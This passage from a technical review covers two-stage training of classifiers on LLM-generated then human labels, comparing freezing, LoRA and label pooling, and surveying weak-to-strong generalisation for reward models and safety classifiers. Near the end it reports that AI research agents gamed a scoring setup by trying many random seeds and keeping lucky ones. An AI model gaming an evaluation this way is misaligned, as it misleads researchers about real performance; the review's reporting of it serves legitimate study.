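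These results do not show the effect of freezing the encoder in CheXbert's second stage, because neither baseline had a first stage. Ordinary BERT was never trained to summarise reports for this task, whereas the encoder trained on weak labels already supported an F1 of 0.755. The low learning rate may also have limited the frozen versions' scores. Smit and colleagues trained all their models at 2 × 10⁻⁵ with the Adam optimiser, which moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step. A head weight would need about 50,000 steps to move by 1, or some 1,200 passes over 750 reports in batches of 18. They trained until the score stopped improving, but it is easy to mistake such slow progress for convergence.

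Other experiments found smaller gaps. *What Would Elsa Do?* (2019) reports that BERT-type models kept 64% of their full quality on average when only the output layers could change, and nearly all of it when half the layers could. Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026) compared frozen and trained versions of RoBERTa-large in *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*. The table shows average accuracy in percent. Every method also used up to 1,024 more labelled texts to choose its settings.

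| Method | 11 development tasks, 512 labels | 11 development tasks, 8,192 labels | 6 new tasks, 512 labels | 6 new tasks, 8,192 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, simple head | 87.2 | 91.3 | 63.0 | 69.5 |
| Frozen, elaborate head | 93.8 | 95.0 | 70.7 | 73.9 |
| LoRA | 93.4 | 94.6 | 69.6 | 73.7 |
| Everything trained | 93.2 | 94.7 | 70.2 | 74.3 |

The simple head uses only the encoder's last layer. The elaborate one runs the encoder on 17 versions of each text, most of them wrapped in different fill-in-the-blank sentences, and selects among 113 ways of combining the outputs of its top 12 layers. It matched full training on average, so the encoder still held much of the information that the simple head missed. This suggests that, in the two-stage recipe, a head that uses several layers might recover a distinction that the first stage weakened in the last layer. But Uddin and colleagues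 designed their method while looking at the results on the 11 development tasks, and on the new tasks it did slightly worse than full training with 8,192 labels. Running the encoder 17 times for each prediction also removes much of the student's speed advantage over an LLM.

Freezing helped most when there were few labels. With 64 or 128 labels, the elaborate frozen version beat LoRA and full training by 1.2 to 3.5 points. With 16 labels per class, it beat LoRA by 3.8 points and full training by 5.3. Full training on so few examples can also produce a classifier that gives every text the same label.

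Zhu and colleagues compared full training with LoRA, adapters and BitFit on small human-labelled sets, also without a first stage. They included the last three because earlier work had found that they matched or beat full training when labels were few. No method was best on every dataset, and on CoNLL-03 all four outperformed the weakly supervised COSINE with just 50 human-labelled sentences. The results show that small added parts can learn a task from few labels, but because these students started from ordinary RoBERTa, they don't show whether such parts can also remove a mistake learned from an LLM.

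### Why the starting head matters

Training the whole classifier can damage the encoder if the head starts out wrong. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of adapting pretrained image models, testing each on images like those in the training set and on images that differed from them. In one case, the training set contained satellite photographs of North America, and the second test set contained photographs of Africa and Europe. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

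| What they trained | Similar images | Images from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, with a random head | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

A small model with invented numbers shows the mechanism. The model predicts v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where v is the head and b₁ and b₂ are the encoder's weights. The correct output is always 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the encoder is already correct and only v needs to change, to 2. Every training example has x₂ = 0.

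If the head starts at 0 and only the head can change, it rises to 2 and the model is right everywhere. If all the weights can change, the head and b₁ rise together and stop when their product reaches 2, at about v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. No training example involves x₂, so b₂ stays at 1. The model still fits the training examples, but for x₂ = 1 it predicts about 1.25 instead of 2. If the head had started at 2, training would not have changed any of the weights.

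In the recipe, the human-labelled texts correspond to the training examples, and any kind of text they leave out corresponds to x₂. A student that starts the second stage with a new random head could therefore get worse at kinds of posts that people never labelled. The head from the first stage is a much better starting point, even with some errors, and Smit and colleagues kept it when they trained CheXbert.

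The same argument applies to the first stage, which does begin with a random head. Briefly training only the head on the weak labels before unfreezing the encoder takes little compute. In one of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, training the head first changed the encoder's outputs only about a twentieth as much as training everything at once. Their experiments used images and correct labels, so the size of the benefit for text is uncertain.

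### Choosing which layers to train

The best part to train depends on how the second dataset differs from the first, and it is not always the head. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, trained image classifiers on a large dataset, then adapted them to a smaller, different one by training one block of layers and freezing the rest. When the second dataset had the same images with the labels reversed, so that class 0 became class 9, training the head worked best because the encoder still represented each image correctly. When the images were blurred or noisy, training the first block worked best. When the classes contained new kinds of object, training a middle block worked best.

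By analogy, the head is the natural place to correct errors learned from an LLM that flags too many posts of every kind or confuses two whole classes. Errors specific to one kind of text may need changes to deeper layers, particularly if the first stage trained the encoder to represent two kinds of text similarly.

Lee and colleagues found that the best single block beat full training on every dataset, but a developer does not know the best block in advance. On satellite photographs, training the last three blocks gave 44.9% accuracy, compared with 38.9% for training everything and 36.9% for training only the last layer. On images of tissue from different hospitals, training the last three blocks gave 87.5% and full training gave 92.3%. In their tests on corrupted images, the advantage of a single block shrank as the second set grew. In *STELLA* (2026), which uses GPT-2 to recognise physical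 activities from body sensors, training the last two blocks also gave mixed results, and training all of GPT-2 was worse than freezing it.

### Freezing in the first stage instead

Wrong labels tend to do more damage when more of the model can change. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2024 study in which LoRA, adapters and similar methods generally withstood 20% to 60% wrong labels better than full training did, which the study attributed to their limited capacity to memorise. *Label Noise* (2024) reports significant improvements from the related approach of training a classifier on the output of a feature extractor, the counterpart of an encoder, while treating every label as correct. When the labels are correct, training the whole model is usually better, as Kumar and colleagues found on images like those in the training set.

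This suggests freezing most of the model while the labels are unreliable and unfreezing it when they are good. *Vision-Language Models are Strong Noisy Label Detectors* (2024) does this. It trains small added parts on the noisy labels, selects the examples whose labels look right, then removes the added parts and trains the whole model on the selected examples.

This order has a serious drawback in the recipe, because much of the first stage's value comes from teaching the encoder the task, and a frozen encoder cannot learn it. LoRA would be a compromise, since it lets the encoder learn while limiting how many individual mistakes it can memorise. It would do less against systematic errors, because 300,000 parameters are more than enough to learn a simple rule such as "posts about foreign countries are about immigration".

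### Forgetting, learning rates and when to stop

Forgetting is the loss of earlier learning as a model trains on something new. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, saw it when they trained all the layers of a pretrained language model as a classifier. On film reviews, the error was lowest after the first pass through the data, then rose. They proposed unfreezing the layers one at a time, from the top down, and giving lower layers smaller learning rates. They also used a learning rate that rises quickly at first and then falls slowly. The table gives error rates in percent on validation texts.

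| Training method | Film reviews | Questions | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 6.49 | 16.09 | 8.38 |
| Everything at once | 6.87 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
| Everything at once, lower rates for lower layers | 5.57 | 6.21 | 5.62 |
| Releasing layers one at a time | 6.37 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
| All three techniques | 5.00 | 5.69 | 5.38 |

Unfreezing the layers gradually made almost no difference by itself, while smaller learning rates for the lower layers helped on all three tasks. A low learning rate partly freezes a layer. Howard and Ruder's model had only three layers, and they divided the rate by 2.6 from each layer to the one below. The same factor across BERT's 12 layers would give the bottom layer about 1/95,000 of the head's rate, which in practice freezes it, so a deeper encoder needs a smaller factor.

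The usual learning rate for full training of a BERT-sized student is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Smit and colleagues, Lu and Smith, Shubeli and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues all used it, and Smit and colleagues kept it for both stages. BitFit needs a higher rate, and Zhu and colleagues used 10⁻⁴. A head on a frozen encoder needs a much higher rate still, or an exact method such as logistic regression.

Long training on a few human labels does less harm than one might expect. Zhu and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps on ten film reviews, which meant 6,000 passes over each review, yet accuracy stayed about level. This is probably because a text hardly changes the parameters once the student fits it. When they trained on human labels alone, the loss usually levelled off within 300 steps.

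Early stopping does not prevent the damage from a randomly initialized head. Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point using images from a different source than the training images. On those same images, training the whole model reached 61.3% accuracy, while training only the head reached 67.1%.

Freezing the encoder does not protect rare classes, because the head is still trained and has separate weights for each class. If no human-labelled text belongs to a class, training on any text in the second stage lowers that class's score. The effect is weak when the student already gives the class a low probability, and strongest on texts that resemble the class. Including a few human-labelled examples of every class is a better safeguard than freezing.

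Replacing the head makes this problem worse, because the new head learns the classes and their proportions only from the human set. It also has many weights to fit, so Kirichenko and colleagues used a penalty that pushes unneeded ones to zero. They found that refitting the head works significantly better when it is done on examples that the encoder did not train on. A developer who plans to refit the head should therefore keep the texts for human labelling out of the weakly labelled set.

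Fitting a head on a frozen encoder takes minutes because the encoder processes each text only once, so a developer can easily try it alongside full training. A small validation set will rarely show which is better, though, because these methods often differ by only a few points.

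## Is training in two steps better than mixing the labels?

Training in two steps usually works better than pooling, which means training once on the weak and human labels together, but few experiments have compared the two on the same data. Plain pooling gives every label the same weight, so thousands of weak labels can outweigh a few hundred human ones. Training in two steps avoids this, but during the second step the classifier may lose correct patterns it learned only from the weak labels. Keeping some weak labels in the second step reduces that risk and does little harm if those labels are accurate.

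### What pooling does to the loss

Let L_weak(θ) be the average cross-entropy loss over N weakly labelled texts, and L_human(θ) the average over n human-labelled texts. Pooled training reduces a weighted sum of the two:

L(θ) = (1 − α) L_weak(θ) + α L_human(θ)

Here α is the human labels' share of the loss. If each human label counts w times as much as a weak one, then

α = wn / (N + wn)

In plain pooling w is 1, so α is the fraction of labels that came from people. Kurniawan and colleagues pooled 1,497 human labels with 11,451 weak ones, so α was 11.6%. Each human label would need a weight of about 7.6 for the two sources to count equally. Drawing half of every batch (the texts used for one parameter update) from the human-labelled set has the same effect on average.

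Two-stage training uses the same two losses one after the other. The second-stage loss does not include the weak labels, so they affect the final student only through θ₁, the parameters that stage starts from. Other designs amount to different schedules for α.

| Design | Human labels' share of the loss, α |
|---|---|
| Two-stage recipe | 0, then 1 |
| Plain pooling | n/(N + n) throughout |
| Weighted pooling | A chosen value throughout |
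| Weak labels first, then a mixture | 0, then a chosen value |
| Human labels first, then a mixture | 1, then a lower value |

In the earlier invented example, the LLM's labels give posts about foreign countries a 0.91 chance of being about immigration, when the correct value is 0.05. If such posts are equally common in both sets, a flexible student trained on the pool learns the weighted average 0.91(1 − α) + 0.05α. With α at 11.6%, this is 0.81, so the student still flags the post about a holiday in Portugal. To avoid this, each human label must count about seven times as much as a weak one, or about 70 times as much if there are ten times as many weak labels.

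The same problem appears in the bias–variance illustration, where the whole weak set was worth 100 human labels regardless of its size. With 11,451 weak labels, the best weight for each human label would be about 115 times that of a weak label, and doubling the weak set would double it. In the two-stage recipe, by contrast, adding weak labels does not reduce the human labels' share of the second stage.

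Pooling can help with kinds of text that people never labelled, because the student keeps training on the weak labels for those texts until the end. In the two-stage recipe, the second stage doesn't train on those texts, so the student's earlier answers on them can change. Pooling is therefore better for these texts if the weak labels are right, but if they are wrong, the student keeps learning their errors.

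If a text has both kinds of label, the developer should drop the weak one, as Shubeli and colleagues did. Otherwise the same text can appear in the pool with contradictory labels.

### Pooling cybersecurity tweets

Kurniawan and colleagues trained four encoders pretrained on cybersecurity text to recognise tweets with concrete information about a cyber threat. The table shows F1 on 400 held-out tweets, averaged over five runs.

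| Student | 1,497 human labels | 1,497 weak labels | 11,451 weak labels | Human and weak labels pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTI-BERT | 0.954 | 0.924 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| CySecBERT | 0.951 | 0.922 | 0.933 | 0.936 |
| SecRoBERTa | 0.935 | 0.902 | 0.924 | 0.939 |
| SecureBERT 2.0 | 0.947 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.945 |

Pooling the LLM and human labels gave better results than human labels alone for SecRoBERTa, the weakest of the four students when trained only on human labels, and worse results for the other three. SecRoBERTa's gain amounts to about two more correct tweets out of 400, and CTI-BERT's loss to about 12 fewer.

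CTI-BERT shows how little the human labels can matter in a pool. On their own they gave an F1 of 0.954, but adding them to the weak labels raised F1 by only 0.0005. At equal numbers, human labels also taught every student more than weak ones did, and plain pooling ignores this difference. (The 1,497 weak labels were a single random subset that Kurniawan and colleagues reused in every run, so another subset might give slightly different scores.)

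The teacher, Llama-3.3-70B, was right on about 90% of a human-labelled sample of these tweets. At that rate, about 1,100 of the 11,451 weak labels are wrong, which is nearly as many as there are human labels. The teacher also made more false positives than false negatives, with a precision of 0.906 and a recall of 0.939. Similarly, three of the students trained on the pooled labels had precision 3.4 to 3.9 points lower than after human-only training, while their recall fell by less than a point or rose.

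These differences are only suggestive. Kurniawan and colleagues found overall differences among human-only, LLM-only and pooled training for every student model. But with five paired runs, the test they used to compare two methods cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, so no single comparison could reach the usual 0.05 threshold. They also did not try giving the human labels more weight or training in two stages. The result is evidence against plain pooling, but it does not show that the LLM labels were useless.

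Simply pooling the labels makes more sense when the two kinds are about equally good, as the labels from GPT-5.2 and those from crowd workers were in the TikTok study.

A developer who pools labels of unequal quality can weight them by source, as Wang and colleagues did, or weight each label individually. *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025) describes a method that weights each LLM label according to how training on it proceeds. Its mean error was 1.56% lower than DivideMix's and 2.13% lower than CoTeach's, two older methods for learning from wrong labels. Those methods also differ from it in ways other than the weights, so the comparison does not show how much the weights contributed.

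### The same labels, combined in different ways

Zhu and colleagues compared two-stage training with two ways of mixing the labels, using the same weak and human labels for each. They either added the human-labelled texts to the weakly labelled set and trained on everything, or filled half of each batch with human-labelled texts. Two-stage training beat both in most cases, sometimes by a large margin. They plot these results but don't report the exact numbers.

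Plain pooling was unlikely to do well in this test because the human labels were such a small share of the data. The news dataset has 96,000 weakly labelled articles, so even 50 human labels for each of its four classes make up only 0.2% of the pool. Training on that pool is almost the same as training on the weak labels alone.

It is less obvious why balanced batches also did worse, but the small number of human-labelled texts probably explains it. With five human labels per class, the news dataset has only 20 human-labelled articles. If half of a batch of 32 comes from those 20, the student sees nearly all of them at every step and soon fits them. From then on, the LLM-labelled half causes most of the changes to the student because it keeps supplying new texts and new mistakes, so the human labels have less than half of the influence.

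The weak labels in this experiment came from hand-written rules. An accurate LLM would make fewer mistakes, so keeping its labels in training until the end should do less harm.

A Thai language tool provides some evidence for this. In *khammoon*, Sirichotedumrong, Na-Thalang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to split Thai text, which has no spaces between words, into its smallest meaningful units. The network decides, for each character, whether a new unit begins there. An LLM, Qwen3-30B, labelled about 70 million characters of text, and trained annotators labelled 1,484 sentences for training.

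In one study, every classifier trained first on the LLM's labels. The second stage then used either only human labels or batches in which half the labels came from the LLM. Mixing lowered F1 by 0.0043, and the drop shrank to 0.0013 and then 0.0002 as the researchers corrected the LLM's labels. The pooled loss explains this pattern, since its two terms stop conflicting when the LLM's labels agree with the human ones. Even the largest drop was small, although 0.0043 matters more than usual on a task where the final model's F1 is 0.992.

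Sirichotedumrong and colleagues chose the mixture anyway. The human-labelled sentences never mention COVID-19 and always split text at hyphens. After a second stage on those sentences alone, the network split "COVID-19" into three pieces. The corrected LLM labels kept it whole in 1,088 of its 1,115 occurrences, so the network had learned the correct form in the first stage and lost it in the second. Errors on a rare name like this barely affect an average score.

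This network has only about a million parameters and had no self-supervised pretraining, so it learned nearly everything from the labels. A pretrained encoder might forget less, but it could still have the same problem, because the human labels taught a rule that was right for the sentences people had labelled and wrong elsewhere. Mixing in weak labels is most useful when the human-labelled set is narrow and the weak labels are good on the texts it leaves out.

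Human labels can also be used to correct the weak labels before training. The LLM's errors were systematic. On the human-labelled development sentences, it missed 2,859 boundaries inside Thai text, and the 20 strings it most often got wrong accounted for 39% of these errors. It often kept common compounds whole, such as the Thai words for "community" and "book", when the guideline required a split.

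Sirichotedumrong and colleagues first found strings that the annotators had split in the same way at least twice, and applied those splits to the whole LLM-labelled collection. This added 558,217 boundaries and removed 115,946. They then trained a network in two steps, first on the repaired labels and then on the human ones, and used it to improve the repaired labels further by relabelling positions between Thai letters.

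The first repair works because the same string usually needs the same split. It would be hard to apply to posts that an LLM mistakes for posts about immigration, because those have no fixed wording.

### Synthetic text first, checked text second

An LLM can write the training texts as well as label them. Macalaba and Solatorio (2026), in *AI for Monitoring and Classifying Data Used in Research Literature*, used such synthetic text to train models that find mentions of datasets in research papers. They trained first on the synthetic examples, then on a curated set that included human annotations and LLM-checked examples. They lowered the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁵ in the first stage to 5 × 10⁻⁶ in the second, which limits how much the curated examples can change the model.

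An earlier version of their system also trained in two stages and used the small LLM Phi-3-mini. The table gives its scores in percent. The last column is a version of F1 that weights precision more than recall.

| Training data for Phi-3-mini | Precision | Recall | Weighted F score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated only | 55.7 | 65.5 | 57.6 |
| Synthetic only | 60.0 | 70.0 | 61.8 |
| Synthetic and curated | 69.5 | 80.7 | 71.4 |

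Training on both LLM-generated and human labels beat training on the better of the two alone by almost ten points. This supports combining them, but Macalaba and Solatorio did not train on the two sets mixed together, so the gain may have little to do with the order. Finishing on real text is still a sensible choice when the LLM writes the text too. Its sentences can differ from real ones in style as well as in their labels, and training on real text last lets the classifier adjust to both differences.

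### Human labels first

Sometimes a developer needs the human labels to produce the weak ones. In *TADDLE*, Duan and Li (2026) trained a model to detect deficient peer reviews written by LLMs. They had other LLMs write reviews in an assigned role, such as a competent reviewer or one who misreads figures. The role serves as a weak label, which can be wrong because an LLM does not always follow its role.

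Duan and Li first trained the model on 1,080 reviews labelled by experts. They then used it to label the synthetic reviews and kept only those where its label matched the assigned role. This left 2,705 reviews, which they mixed with the 1,080 expert-labelled ones for the second stage. Human-labelled reviews thus fell from 100% of the training data to 29%.

F1 rose from 0.749 after the first stage to 0.823 after the second. However, the test set has only 90 reviews, 28 of them deficient, and the rise in accuracy from 85.6% to 90.0% is a difference of four reviews. Duan and Li report that even their system's 16-point lead over the best rival is not statistically significant on this set. They did not test a final stage on the expert labels alone, which would have taken little extra work because they already had those labels.

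Using human labels first is reasonable when they train the labeller or filter its output. Finishing training on a mixture of human and LLM-generated labels is riskier, because the filter removes labels that disagree with the assigned role but keeps those where the role and the model make the same mistake.

### Human and LLM labels in fixed shares

Graehl (2026), in *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed*, mixed LLM and human labels because neither was a clean reference. The student model, XLM-R-large, marks personal information in 35 languages so that software can remove it. The LLMs labelled text using Graehl's categories. The human labels came from existing collections with other categories, which Graehl mapped to the new ones.

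Graehl trained an earlier model mainly on such human-labelled collections. Its F1 was 86.4% on development texts similar to its training data, but 42.5% on new court judgments. Training the new student only on those human labels in the final step would probably have pulled it back towards the old collections.

Graehl therefore fixed the share of training examples drawn from each source. An earlier version of the final model drew 40% of its examples from 80,099 human-labelled texts and the rest from 38,700 LLM-labelled ones. Each human-labelled text was thus drawn about a third as often as each LLM-labelled one, the reverse of the usual weighting. The final model had 88,512 LLM-labelled texts and drew half of its examples from each source.

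In a matched experiment, drawing 40% of the training examples from the human-labelled collections raised F1 by ten points on human-labelled test texts and did not lower it on LLM-labelled ones. Part of this gain probably comes from the model learning the collections' conventions, because at least one collection, the Arabic Wojood, supplied both training and test texts.

The exact share of human labels mattered much less than including them at all. A 25% share did about as well as 40% in one experiment, though the two versions also differed in which texts they included. In a later experiment, raising the share from 30% to 40% improved the score, which then stayed nearly flat up to 60%. That score gave 70% of its weight to human-labelled test texts, so it favoured a high human share. Higher shares also left less room for languages that the human collections covered poorly. Above about 42%,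 Graehl had to increase the sampling of Croatian, Korean and Polish to keep enough examples of each.

Pooling also requires care with missing labels. A collection that marks only names and places may still contain unmarked phone numbers, so Graehl treated its unmarked text as a negative example only for the categories the collection covers. Without this rule, the student would learn from the human labels to ignore phone numbers.

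### Testing the order by itself

To test order alone, an experiment would have to keep the labels, the encoder and the number of training steps the same, and change only when the student sees each kind of label. No published study appears to have done this with LLM labels and a pretrained encoder. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the order and the final value of α changed together, so the two-stage recipe might have done better because it ended on human labels only. If so, raising α gradually from 0 to 1 could work just as well. The Thai experiment varied the share of human labels in the second stage but always began with the LLM's labels.

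Without settling this question, a developer can make the most useful comparison by running the second stage twice from the same θ₁, once on human labels alone and once with half of each batch drawn from the weakly labelled data. They can then classify a large set of unlabelled texts with both students and read some of the texts on which the students disagree. A pattern that one student has forgotten, as in the COVID-19 example, should appear among these disagreements even if the validation scores are equal.

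## Does the recipe work when the student is itself a large model?

So far the student has been a small encoder and the teacher usually a much larger LLM. AI developers often need a large student too, when they train reward models, which score an assistant's answers so that further training can favour the better ones, or safety classifiers, which flag dangerous requests or replies. Good human labels for these tasks are scarce because some cases are very hard to judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which people could not reliably check for safety. If experts can judge only a few hundred such cases, a cheaper source has to label the rest.

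The experiments so far suggest that training a large student on cheap labels first helps when good labels are few, and that the benefit shrinks as the number of good labels grows. But no experiment follows the recipe exactly. In some, the cheap labels came from people, and in others, the good labels came from a model or a benchmark's answer key.

### A student that outperforms its teacher

Burns and colleagues studied what happens when a supervisor is less capable than the model it supervises, using a small model in place of human supervisors. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as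 pretraining the smallest.

The large models beat their teachers in almost every setting, an effect that Burns and colleagues call weak-to-strong generalisation. Their explanation is that pretraining has already given the large model most of the abilities it needs, so the labels only have to indicate which ones to use. They measure the effect by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

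All three scores are measured against correct labels, and the ceiling is the large model's score when it is trained on correct labels. If the teacher is 60% accurate, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

A small student trained by a strong teacher often recovers none of the gap between the teacher's score and its own ceiling. In the OntoNotes experiment described earlier, the LLM scored 66.2, its student scored 65.5 and the ceiling was 82.0, so the PGR was about −0.04. PGR is not meaningful when the teacher scores above the student's ceiling.

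A large student's pretraining may also help it correctly label examples that were too hard for a weak teacher, whereas a small encoder's pretraining would not correct a strong teacher's misinterpretation of the categories.

The PGR varied a lot between tasks. On 22 language benchmarks, it was above 20% even with very weak teachers and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 40% when the teacher was nearly as large as the student. The weak labels did worst on the task closest to supervising an assistant, which used the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The PGR there was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

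Burns and colleagues point out that a student with unlimited weak labels and ordinary training should imitate its teacher perfectly, which would bring the PGR to zero. With limited data, the large students still began to copy their teachers' errors, sometimes well before finishing one pass through the training set. On the language benchmarks, choosing the best stopping point with correct labels gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than choosing it with weak labels. On reward modelling, the gain was about 5 points. A developer with some human labels could get part of this gain by using them to choose when to stop.

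Larger students copied their teachers' errors less than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to do so. The kind of error also seems to matter, since students in early experiments by Burns and colleagues generalised better when the teacher's errors were harder to imitate. Large students may therefore still copy errors like the foreign-country rule, which any student can learn easily.

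Burns and colleagues also added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confident predictions, including those that contradict the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly hurt smaller students. Mallen and Belrose, who did add a second stage on correct labels, gained little from the confidence term with Llama-3 8B.

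The analogy with people supervising a more capable AI system is imperfect. Text written by people contains many correct answers to questions like those in the benchmarks, so pretraining may have made the abilities they test unusually easy to bring out. A future model may also have learned a lot about how people judge things, which would make human errors easier for it to imitate than a small model's errors are for GPT-4.

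### An error that more weak labels do not remove

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) proves that two common ways of using weak labels can leave an error that adding more weak labels cannot remove. The proof treats a large model as a mixture of "concepts", such as a desirable and an undesirable persona. The strong model already gives the right answers within each concept but uses the concepts in the wrong proportions, while the weak teacher has the right proportions but gives biased answers within each concept.

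The first method, weak training, fits the student to the weak labels while keeping some of its original behaviour, so it can inherit bias from both. If the strong model's default answer is 0.3 too high and the weak labels are 0.1 too high, a student that weights them equally ends up 0.2 too high, and more data only makes it settle more firmly on that value. No weighting removes the error unless the two biases have opposite signs.

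The second method, label refinement, puts weakly labelled examples in the strong model's prompt, has it write new labels, and trains it on those. The new labels are better if the model infers the intended concept from the examples. But if it infers the right concept 90% of the time, 10% of the refined labels will reflect the wrong one, however many labels there are. Somerstep and colleagues show that this error can become very small when the teacher's answers differ sharply between concepts, because the strong model can then tell the concepts apart.

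Somerstep and colleagues also tested weak training and refinement by trying to teach GPT-4o-mini a persona from the answers of four small open models. Weak training lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy. Refinement preserved it but transferred only part of the persona. A third procedure grouped the strong model's own outputs into clusters and trained on the cluster closest to the weak answers. It transferred the persona without lowering accuracy, but they describe it as idealised and doubt that it would work for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

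The proof depends on strong assumptions. The strong model must be right within every concept, its default behaviour can differ from the target only in the proportions of the concepts, and the mathematical form of the answers must be known. The learner also never gets a correct label for the target task.

The two-stage recipe violates this last assumption. As the number of human labels grows, training on them can bring a sufficiently flexible student to the right answer, so the impossibility result does not apply. The theorem does not show how many labels this would take. If only the proportions of two personas need correcting, a few could be enough, since a proportion estimated from 100 labels has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. But if the student also learned the teacher's biased answers within each concept during the first stage, training on the human labels has to correct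 those too.

Other theorists are more optimistic because they start from different assumptions. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for one regression setting that the student can beat its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the disagreement is 0.03 on the same scale, the student's error is at most 0.07. In their analysis of classification, the student is limited mainly by the quality of the teacher and by too much training on the teacher's labels.

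### Attempts to close the gap in 2026

*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students trained on weak labels still perform worse than those trained on correct ones, and that confidently wrong labels are most harmful when the new data differ from the old. Its method trains small functions on a model's internal activity to decide which weak labels to trust.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion that had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

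One of the agents' methods, which reached 0.78, extends the error model with rates p and q described earlier. It estimates how often the teacher is wrong on each kind of example and combines this with the student's own initial opinion using Bayes' rule. Suppose the student initially gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. If the teacher picks B 40% of the time when A is better and 70% of the time when B is better, the chance that A is better becomes

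(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.70

The student therefore trains on a label that still favours A. Another method, which reached 0.68, trained first on the half of the examples with the most confident weak labels, then on all the examples at half the learning rate. The two-stage recipe uses the opposite order, ending on the cleaner labels.

The score of 0.97 overstates what weak labels can do alone. The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a score computed from them, so in effect they were tuning on a human-labelled set. Wen and colleagues report that some agents exploited this by trying many random seeds and keeping those that happened to score well. The agents could not train on human labels, so the experiment does not show whether a second stage of training on them would have closed the gap with fewer resources.

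The methods also transferred unevenly. The best one worked on mathematics and coding data after retuning, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect the problem was how they asked the model for its initial opinion.

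### Preference models

A reward model trained on comparisons between answers is also called a preference model. It gives each answer a score r, and the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If A scores one point more than B, this is 0.73. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices likely.

Developers trained preference models in two stages before LLM labels were common. The two best-documented cases are only precedents for the recipe, because their first-stage labels came from people's actions online, not from an LLM. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) first trained models on millions of comparisons based on Stack Exchange and Reddit votes and on Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism. They then fine-tuned the models on much smaller sets for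 other tasks, such as choosing the better summary or judging whether an action is moral.

With 500 pairs in the second stage, the first stage clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters but did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped large models, but less. Among small encoders, by contrast, the stronger students gained least. The results probably differ because the first stage in the 500- and 5,000-pair experiments taught a general skill on unrelated material, which perhaps only a large model can apply to a new task.

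Askell and colleagues also found that the first stage works better when it doesn't teach a detailed ranking. They converted each comparison into two simpler ones, which taught the model to mark the better answer "good" and the worse one "bad" without placing all answers on one scale. This raised accuracy after the second stage by about 5% with 500 pairs and 2% with 5,000. They suggest that a model has to unlearn a detailed ranking when the new task ranks answers differently.

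One of their experiments came closer to using model-made data. They replaced the worse text in each Reddit pair with one written by a language model and always treated the human text as better. Training on these pairs transferred much better to one task, and somewhat better to another, than training on pairs of human texts. But both tasks included machine-written text, which may explain the advantage.

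Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied the idea on a larger scale in *WorldPM*. They trained Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million comparisons from Stack Exchange votes, then on HelpSteer2, a set of about 7,000 comparisons by trained human annotators. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the models picked the better answer.

| Test | 7B, human labels only | 7B, votes first | 72B, human labels only | 72B, votes first |
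|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices by chatbot users | 63.3 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| Correct mathematics | 71.0 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 77.2 |
| Correct code | 57.7 | 61.0 | 60.8 | 69.3 |
| Following exact instructions | 58.8 | 57.3 | 59.2 | 63.6 |
| Spotting well-written but wrong answers | 78.9 | 86.6 | 83.1 | 89.8 |

Across all 18 tests of this kind, the first stage raised accuracy by an average of 2.6 points for the 7B model and 3.3 points for the 72B model. Scores fell on three tests for the smaller model and on one for the larger. When Wang and colleagues instead used about 800,000 comparisons in the second stage, the 72B model gained only 0.3 points on average, and 7 of its 18 scores fell. The crossover therefore still exists for a very large student, but the first stage was useful with several thousand human comparisons.

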